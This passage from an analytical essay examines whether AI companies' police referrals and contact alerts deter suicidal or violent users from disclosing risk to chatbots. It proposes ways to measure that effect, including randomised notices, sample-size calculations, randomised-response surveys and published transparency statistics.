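Suicidal planning is much more common, so a larger share of the software's flags would be right. If 1.5 million users show signs of it in a week, as OpenAI's estimate implies, the same software would correctly flag 1.35 million of them and wrongly flag about a million other users, so 57% of its flags would be right. But a flag counts as right here if the person is planning suicide, and most people who consider or even plan suicide do not go on to die by it. If the company sent an ambulance to every flagged user, most would go to people who would have survived the week without one.

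Facebook has used software to look for suicidal posts since 2017. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That figure doesn't measure how many suicides were prevented, and it can't be used to work out b or the share of false positives.

### What ordinary support is worth

Most of the evidence on h consists of users' own accounts. Most respondents in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey found AI helpful, but that doesn't show that it helped them survive a crisis. Among students who used an AI companion, 3% said it had stopped them from attempting suicide, which is the closest figure to what the rule requires.

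Taken literally, the 3% figure makes h about 0.03 and lowers the break-even point in the example from 29% to 12%. The true value could be higher or lower, partly because the 3% is a share of all users, including those who never disclosed a risk.

For some people, h may be zero or negative. More than half of Varadarajan and colleagues' respondents had received a harmful reply from a chatbot at some time. If an assistant's replies do no good, people lose nothing by not disclosing risk to it, and any escalation that helps on average is worthwhile. If the replies do harm, a policy that deters people from disclosing protects them from that harm.

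The case for a strict referral threshold gets stronger as assistants get better at supporting people in danger. When a model responds well to suicidal users, frightening them off deprives them of more help than when it responds badly.

### How far the answer depends on the unknowns

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the harm that reporting averts per disclosure (qb) to the harm that ordinary support averts per disclosure (h).

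| Harm averted by reporting, compared with ordinary support | Share of people who can fall silent before the policy does net harm |
|---|---|
| One hundredth as much | 1% |
| One tenth as much | 9% |
| Two fifths as much (the invented example) | 29% |
| The same amount | 50% |
| Ten times as much | 91% |

Outsiders can't tell which row describes ChatGPT or Claude. They don't know q, because OpenAI has published the number of referrals but not the number of people who disclosed a danger. They know b only from a handful of news stories, and its sign is uncertain for borderline cases. A tenfold error in q, b or h could change the assessment of a policy from clearly beneficial to harmful.

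Because ChatGPT has so many users, even a small drop in disclosures could outweigh the benefit of referrals. Suppose that 40 of OpenAI's 200 referrals in the quarter each averted a serious incident, and that ordinary support averts one incident per 1,000 disclosures. Losing 40,000 disclosures would then cancel the benefit. That is under 3% of the 1.5 million people who may show signs of suicidal planning in a single week. OpenAI apparently doesn't refer suicidal adults to police, so if news of arrests frightens any of them into silence, police referrals do more harm with no added benefit.

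The concern is smaller if ordinary support prevents much less harm than that. If it averts only one incident per 100,000 disclosures, lost disclosures would cancel out the benefit of the referrals only after four million people stopped disclosing. The size of the spillover from violent users to suicidal ones is also a guess.

Alerts to a trusted contact are more likely to prevent more harm than they cause. A mistaken alert may embarrass someone, but it rarely leads to them losing a job or being detained overnight. Even if each alert might avert less harm than a police referral, the feature could still have a net benefit, because it is optional and should deter few people from disclosing risk. This advantage is smaller for alerts to parents, since many teenagers can't choose who is alerted, and a mistaken alert to a violent parent could itself cause a serious incident.

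Edwards tried to measure the net effect of therapists' duties to warn on homicides, without separately estimating the harm from lost disclosures and the harm prevented by warnings. If the 5% increase in that study is right, mandatory duties to warn caused more homicides than they prevented, but the doubts about that figure are too serious to apply the conclusion to AI companies.

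## How could the effect on AI users be measured?

AI companies could measure the effect by randomly choosing which users see a notice about reporting, then comparing how many people in each group disclose a risk. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Cheon and colleagues suggest asking users whether knowing about referral policies makes them less likely to seek help. Outsiders can run surveys without a company's cooperation, but surveys mostly record what people think they would do.

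### What a study should estimate

Among everyone who uses an assistant in a given week while in danger or a danger to someone else, let p₀ be the share who would tell the assistant about the danger if the company never reported anyone, and p₁ the share who tell it under the company's actual policy. The effect of the policy is p₁ − p₀. If 30% would disclose without the policy and 27% do with it, the effect is −3 percentage points, or a tenth fewer disclosures. This is a net figure, since some people may disclose only because they hope a report will bring help.

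The effect of a policy on disclosure is different from the effect of *learning about* the policy. If 40% of the people who would have disclosed have heard of the policy, and learning about it stops 10% of those people from disclosing, the policy removes 4% of disclosures. A company needs to know the policy's overall effect when deciding whether to refer users to the police, and the effect of learning about it when deciding how to explain the policy.

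Both are hard to measure because silence leaves no record. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe may have spent the night planning suicide, and nobody at the company would know. What the company can count is

disclosures counted = people at risk × share who disclose × share of disclosures the software detects.

A 10% fall in the count could come from a 10% fall in any of these three. Nobody knows how many users are at risk, but a study doesn't need that number if it randomly assigns users to two large groups and compares them, because the share at risk will be about the same in both.

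### Showing some users a notice

In the simplest trial, a randomly chosen half of users would see a short notice before their next chat, explaining that staff may read flagged conversations and may contact the police in an emergency. The other half would see a notice of the same length about something unrelated, such as how to export a chat. The company would then count disclosures among all users in each group, including those who closed the app as soon as they saw the notice.

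The control group needs a notice too, because any interruption can put people off. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) studied how privacy and security features affect people's willingness to confide in a chatbot. Participants recognised that multifactor authentication, such as typing in a code sent to a phone, protected them, but it made them less willing to confide because it interrupted them when they felt vulnerable.

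The closest existing model is an experiment on political persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no notice, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions to persuade them. The server running the chatbot received no data on which notice, if any, each participant had seen, so the chatbot could not treat the groups differently.

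The AI label made almost no difference. Opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without it and by 13.1 points with it. When people also saw the instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The label probably failed because people didn't need it; at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. A notice about police referrals could fail for the same reason if most users already assume that companies report threats. Researchers running a trial should therefore ask a sample of users what they believe about reporting before and after they see the notice.

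Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required every participant to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so they couldn't learn whether a notice would stop people from starting a conversation. That would be a serious gap in a study of disclosure, because a frightened user may never open the chat. They also warn that the effect may wear off as people get used to a notice. A one-week trial could therefore overstate the long-term effect.

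An experiment that shows some users a notice about reporting can measure the effect of learning about the policy or being reminded of it. It can't show how much users would disclose without the policy, because users in the control group may have read about arrests. Suppose the notice raises the share of users who know about police referrals from 40% to 70%, and weekly disclosures fall from 150 to 145.5 per 100,000 users. If the notice works only by informing people, the whole drop of 4.5 comes from the 30% of users who learned about referrals from it. Dividing 4.5 by 0.3 gives a drop of 15 per 100,000 among those users. That is a tenth of their disclosures if they would otherwise have disclosed at the average rate. This calculation overstates the effect of learning if the notice also deters people who already knew about the policy but weren't thinking about it.

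A third group could see a more precise notice, such as one stating that the company does not call the police about suicidal thoughts. If that group disclosed more than the group with the general notice, the company could reduce the chilling effect just by rewording its notice. But users may post screenshots of either notice online, and then the groups would know much the same things.

### How many users a trial needs

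Disclosures are rare, so a trial needs a great many users. Let c be the share of users who disclose in a week without the notice and t the share who disclose with it. The number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [c(1 − c) + t(1 − t)] / (c − t)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the notice has no effect. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a week gives c = 0.0015. If the notice reduces disclosures by a tenth, t = 0.00135 and n is about one million. The company would expect about 1,500 people to disclose in the group without the notice and 1,350 in the group with it.

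| Fall in disclosures that the trial should detect | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| One half | 31,000 |
| One quarter | 146,000 |
| One tenth | 990,000 |
| 3% | 11.4 million |

Two million people are about 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI could easily run the one-tenth trial. A university could not recruit that many people or change what ChatGPT shows them.

Errors in the detection software raise the number of users needed. Suppose the software detects 90% of real disclosures but also flags 0.1% of other users by mistake. A 10% fall in real disclosures would then look like a fall of about 6%, because the mistaken flags don't change. The company would need about two million users in each group instead of one million.

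Threats of violence may be much harder to study, which is unfortunate because police referrals are aimed at violent users. If one user in 100,000 disclosed a violent plan each week (an invented figure), detecting a 10% drop would take about 150 million users in each group. OpenAI could in theory do this, but smaller companies could not. Companies would need fewer users if they ran the trial for several months or counted any disclosure of violent thoughts, not only plans.

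Outsiders can do better by recruiting people already at risk. If 30% of participants would normally disclose suicidal thoughts to an assistant during the study, researchers would need about 3,500 people in each group to detect a fall to 27%, or about 290 to detect a fall to 20%. Varadarajan and colleagues recruited their 202 respondents through an ordinary survey website, so it seems feasible to recruit several hundred people, which would be enough to detect a large chilling effect but probably not a small one.

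### Introducing a policy in some places first

A company could also introduce a policy in a few countries at a time, in random order, and compare changes in disclosure between countries that have it and countries that don't have it yet. This would measure the effect of the policy itself, including any publicity it attracts. Edwards made a similar comparison to study duty-to-warn laws, but had to rely on the dates when states happened to pass them.

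Companies don't seem to vary their policies this way now. None of the documents that Cheon and colleagues analysed set different referral criteria for different countries. If a company did, people in countries without the policy might still think it covered them, because an arrest in Florida makes news in France. The number of countries also limits the precision of the results, because a policy that starts in ten countries gives researchers only ten policy changes to study, however many millions of people live there.

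A change that affects only one topic could also help measure the effect. In August 2026, OpenAI planned to add alerts about eating disorders within weeks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Apparently these would go to parents, like the existing alerts about acute distress. OpenAI could compare teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's with those whose accounts aren't.

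Suppose that weekly disclosures of eating disorders fell from 40 to 30 per 10,000 linked teenagers after the change, and from 40 to 36 per 10,000 unlinked ones. If disclosures by linked teenagers would otherwise have followed the same trend, they would have fallen to 36 rather than 30, so the alerts reduced them by a sixth.

The assumption about the trend is the weak point, because teenagers who agree to link their accounts may get on better with their parents and may react differently to a new school year. Conversations about self-harm would also be a flawed comparison, even though the rules for those had not changed. Teenagers who hear that ChatGPT notifies parents about eating disorders may stop mentioning self-harm too, and the comparison would then hide part of the effect.

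### Before and after an arrest

When newspapers reveal that a company has reported a user to the police, many people learn about its policy at once. A company could use an interrupted time series to look for a drop in its weekly count of disclosures, as Penney did with Wikipedia views after the Snowden revelations. The study would cost little and put nobody at extra risk, because the arrest has already happened.

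Its main flaw is that other events in the same weeks could also affect disclosure. News sites covered the Florida woman's arrest in early October 2026. According to the list of announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* page, the company posted an update on two of its models on October 7, documentation for another on October 26 and a new version of its rules for model behavior on October 29. On October 30 it announced its first count of police referrals together with new limits on violent conversations. An analyst who found that ChatGPT users disclosed less in November than in September could not tell whether the arrest caused the fall.

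Coverage can also raise the count. Some users will ask an assistant whether it would report them, and others may type a fake threat to see what happens. Software could flag both, and the extra flags could hide a fall in sincere disclosures.

Analysts could strengthen this method by checking whether disclosures fell more in places where the arrest got heavy coverage, and whether conversations about embarrassing but harmless medical problems also changed. They could also run the same analysis on dates when nothing happened. If it often finds drops on those dates too, a drop after the arrest is only weak evidence that the arrest deterred users.

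### Finding out where people went instead

To learn whether users stopped disclosing risk altogether or disclosed it elsewhere, researchers could recruit people at risk, survey them every few weeks and ask them to donate their chat logs. The surveys would identify who had been in danger and whom they had told, and the logs would show what they had typed to the AI.

Suppose researchers randomly showed half of 400 people with suicidal thoughts a notice about reporting. They might find the following (the numbers are invented):

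| Where the person disclosed | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant they usually use | 60 | 45 |
| Only another assistant or a private model | 10 | 18 |
| Only a friend, relative or professional | 50 | 54 |
| Nowhere | 80 | 83 |

The company would count a quarter fewer disclosures. But of the 15 people missing from its count, 12 would have been displaced and only three would have fallen silent. A real study would need far more participants to measure such a small difference reliably.

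People who agree to share their chats are probably less worried about privacy than most, so the study would tend to underestimate the chilling effect. Participants may also censor themselves because researchers will read the logs. Letting them remove names and places first could help, and the kind of editing software Li and colleagues tested would make this easier. But participants could also delete disclosures, and any who used a private model may leave those chats out.

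Researchers who read the logs need an escalation policy of their own. If a participant had written about a suicide plan the night before, most ethics boards would expect the researchers to act. The researchers would have to explain this policy when recruiting, which could deter the people they most want to study.

### Asking about imaginary situations

In a *vignette experiment*, participants read a short story about someone in trouble and say what they would do in that person's place. Researchers randomly vary details of the story, such as whether the company alerts a sister the user has chosen or calls the police.

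In *LLMs for health* (2026), participants read health scenarios and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to share information such as their medical data with a chatbot. Researchers could adapt this measure by adding a sentence about the company's reporting policy and checking whether the ratings fall.

Vignettes are good for comparing policies that no company has tried. A few thousand people could rate dozens of combinations of recipient, threshold and notice, and none of them would need to be in danger. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) presented scenarios in which someone receives a user's chatbot data, and found that the purpose made no significant difference to attitudes toward sharing it, even when the purpose was fighting terrorism. Telling users that referrals save lives may therefore not reassure them, though the survey did not measure willingness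 to disclose.

But vignettes, like all surveys about intentions, measure what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do. They also draw attention to a rule that many real users never think about. They are therefore better for ranking policies than for predicting how many people each would deter from disclosing risk.

### Letting people answer without exposing themselves

Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT for fear of being reported may hide them from a survey for the same reason. *Randomised response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects respondents by making each answer ambiguous.

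Suppose the question is "In the past month, have you kept a danger to yourself or others from a chatbot because you feared being reported?" Each participant rolls a die where nobody else can see it. Anyone who rolls a 1 answers "yes" whatever the truth is, and anyone who rolls a 6 answers "no". Everyone else answers truthfully. If π is the true share of people who kept something back, the expected share of "yes" answers is

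1/6 + (4/6)π.

If 1,000 people take part and 120 of them have kept something back, about 167 people will roll a 1 and say "yes". About 667 will answer truthfully, and 80 of those will say "yes", for a total of 247. The researchers see only that total. They subtract the expected 167 and divide the remaining 80 by 667, which gives the correct answer of 12%.

If the police later seized the answers, a "yes" would prove little, because only about 100 of the 247 people who said "yes" would have kept something back, and nobody could tell which ones. But the method is less precise than a direct question that everyone answered honestly. To match that precision in this example, the researchers would need about four times as many participants.

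The method fails if people don't follow the instructions. A nervous participant who rolls a 1 may still refuse to say "yes". Online participants should use a physical die, because they have no reason to trust one that the survey website rolls.

In a *list experiment*, half the participants see four harmless statements, such as "I used a chatbot to plan a meal", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one, that they have kept something back. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.22, about 12% of people have kept something back. Participants can count the sensitive statement without revealing that it is true of them, unless all five are true. Researchers should therefore choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

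List experiments are even less precise. If answers typically vary by about one statement from person to person, a survey with 500 people in each half would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The result of 12% would be consistent with anything from almost nobody to about a quarter of participants. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 19,000 people in each half.

Neither method alone shows that a policy caused people to stay silent, because they may misjudge why they did. Researchers could solve this by showing a notice about reporting to a random subset of participants, waiting a month and then asking everyone whether they had kept a danger from a chatbot for any reason. The difference between the groups would be the effect of the notice, and the die would protect the people who answered.

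### Why counts change when people don't

**The model** can change how much people disclose, as Cao and colleagues found with chatbots that seemed empathetic. If a company released a warmer model in the same month as a stricter reporting policy, disclosures could rise even if the policy frightened people. A model that asks more follow-up questions would also draw out thoughts that users didn't share with an older one.

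**The software that counts disclosures** changes too. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised Canada's AI minister to strengthen its detection systems and periodically reassess its automated thresholds for violent activity. A lower threshold produces more flags from the same conversations. A company could instead run one fixed version of the software over both old and new conversations, but it would have to keep the old ones.

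Human readers aren't a perfect standard either. Three researchers in Varadarajan and colleagues' study sorted passages from Reddit posts about using AI for support into eight broad categories. Their agreement score was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Recognising a suicide plan may be easier, but people will still disagree about vague remarks, which matter most if users are becoming more careful.

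**The users being counted** can also change. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that since August 2026 the company has automatically placed anyone it believes is under 18 in a separate version of ChatGPT. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now keeps checking for new signs of a user's age and moves people when it sees fit. Disclosures by "teenagers" could therefore rise or fall because the group's members have changed.

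Some new features directly prevent disclosures. When ChatGPT ends a chat over violence or OpenAI pauses the account, the user drops out of the count without having decided to keep quiet. The teen version also lets families set "Quiet Hours" when ChatGPT isn't available, so teenagers can't disclose anything to it during those hours.

Randomising who sees the notice controls for all of these changes as long as they affect both groups equally. It does not control for coded language, because the notice itself may cause it. Suppose 1,500 people in each group disclose a suicide plan, but those who saw the notice use vaguer words or claim to be writing a novel. If the software detects 90% of the plain disclosures and 80% of the disguised ones, it will count 1,350 in one group and 1,200 in the other. The company would report an 11% fall in disclosures even though the same number of people disclosed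 in each group.

Trained readers could check for disguised disclosures by examining a random sample of conversations from both groups, including ones the software didn't flag, without knowing who saw the notice. Because disclosures are rare, the readers would have to concentrate on conversations the software rated as borderline. Disguised disclosures still matter, since a user who claims to be a novelist may get writing advice instead of help.

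### Is it right to run a trial that might silence people?

If a notice reduced disclosures by a tenth, a trial with a million users in each group would lead about 150 people at risk to keep quiet in one week. One of them might have got help by speaking, which is a serious objection to running the trial.

The main reply is that companies already have these policies and users learn about them from the news. If learning about reporting reduces disclosures by a tenth, and everyone eventually learns about it, roughly 150,000 fewer ChatGPT users would disclose suicidal planning each week. A short trial that led to a less frightening policy could preserve far more disclosures than it deterred. Users are also entitled to know that a company may report them. Cheon and colleagues consider advance notice a requirement for any justified referral, which would make leaving the control group uninformed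 harder to defend than informing the treatment group.

This reply supports only trials of truthful notices. A company should not promise some users confidentiality that it won't provide. It also should not switch off police referrals for a random half of users, because someone could be killed after the company deliberately ignored a clear threat. The least objectionable trials would compare a vague notice with a precise one, or show everyone the same notice but randomly choose who sees it a few weeks earlier.

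Getting consent is awkward because asking people to join a study of whether police referrals deter suicidal users would tell them about the referrals. A company could instead ask users in advance whether they agree to tests of safety messages in general, and explain each test afterwards. US federal rules on research with human subjects generally don't cover a company's privately funded tests of its own product, so companies would have to volunteer for outside ethical review.

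Several safeguards would reduce the danger:

- **Starting small.** With about 31,000 users in each group, a company would have a good chance of detecting a notice that cut disclosures by half. In that case about 24 people would have kept quiet. The company would expand the trial only if it found no sign of such a large fall.
- **A stopping rule.** An independent board would see the results as they came in and end the trial if disclosures fell by more than an agreed amount. Checking five times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. The board could reasonably accept this, because stopping a harmless trial too early costs much less than continuing a harmful one.
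- **Help for everyone.** Both groups would get the same crisis resources, and the notice would explain how to reach a person confidentially.
- **No notices in a crisis.** The company would not show the notice to someone who was already describing a suicide plan.

Under the stopping rule, the board would see a drop in disclosures but would not know whether the people who stopped disclosing had confided in a friend instead or died. Linking users to death records would show who had died, but it would require the kind of identification that may frighten users.

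### What companies would have to publish

The company that can run the best trial also has a reason to hide an unwelcome result. If OpenAI found that referrals deterred suicidal users from disclosing their thoughts, it could face criticism for continuing them, or lawsuits over a later attack if it stopped. An outside team should therefore register the analysis in advance and have the right to publish whatever it finds.

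Outsiders could also learn a lot from regularly published statistics. OpenAI's promised safety report may include some. But Rijo notes that the company has offered "relevant data" without specifying which figures, and that it will decide itself which findings are meaningful.

| What researchers need | What it would help them find out | What OpenAI has published or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly number of users who disclose suicidal thoughts or violence, by country | Whether disclosures change after a new policy or an arrest | One estimate for suicidal planning, from autumn 2025 |
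| Versions and error rates of the detection software | Whether the software changed instead of the users | An explanation of how it trains its systems to detect harm, with no promise of error rates |
| Dates of changes to models, policies and notices | What else could explain a change | Policy changes and new safeguards |
| Conversations flagged, reviewed and escalated | How likely a disclosure is to lead to escalation | More than 200 police referrals in one quarter |
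| What happened after each escalation | How many were false positives | Anonymised examples |
| Trials of notices | Whether learning about the policy deters disclosure | Findings on how well its safeguards work, with no mention of disclosure |

The figures should include the number of people as well as the number of reports. OpenAI says in its child safety statistics that it may submit several reports about the same user, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders. Its statistics on government requests use a better format. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI listed the emergency requests it received (10), the requests for which it disclosed data (1) and the accounts affected (1). A similar table for referrals could list the number of cases its staff reviewed, cases they sent to the police and users involved.

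Regulators could make companies use the same definitions. EU law already requires some services, including ChatGPT's search feature, to report using standard templates. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* describes these templates as a way to make figures consistent and comparable between companies. A template for escalations would let researchers compare ChatGPT with Claude, and it could require companies to combine very small numbers so that nobody could identify a user.

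Half-yearly totals would be too coarse for most of the methods above. OpenAI's first report will cover six months in which the company added an alert for parents, launched a separate version for teenagers and announced that it would end some violent chats, while news of the Florida arrest spread. Researchers could not separate the effects of these events with one number for the whole period, but they might with weekly numbers.
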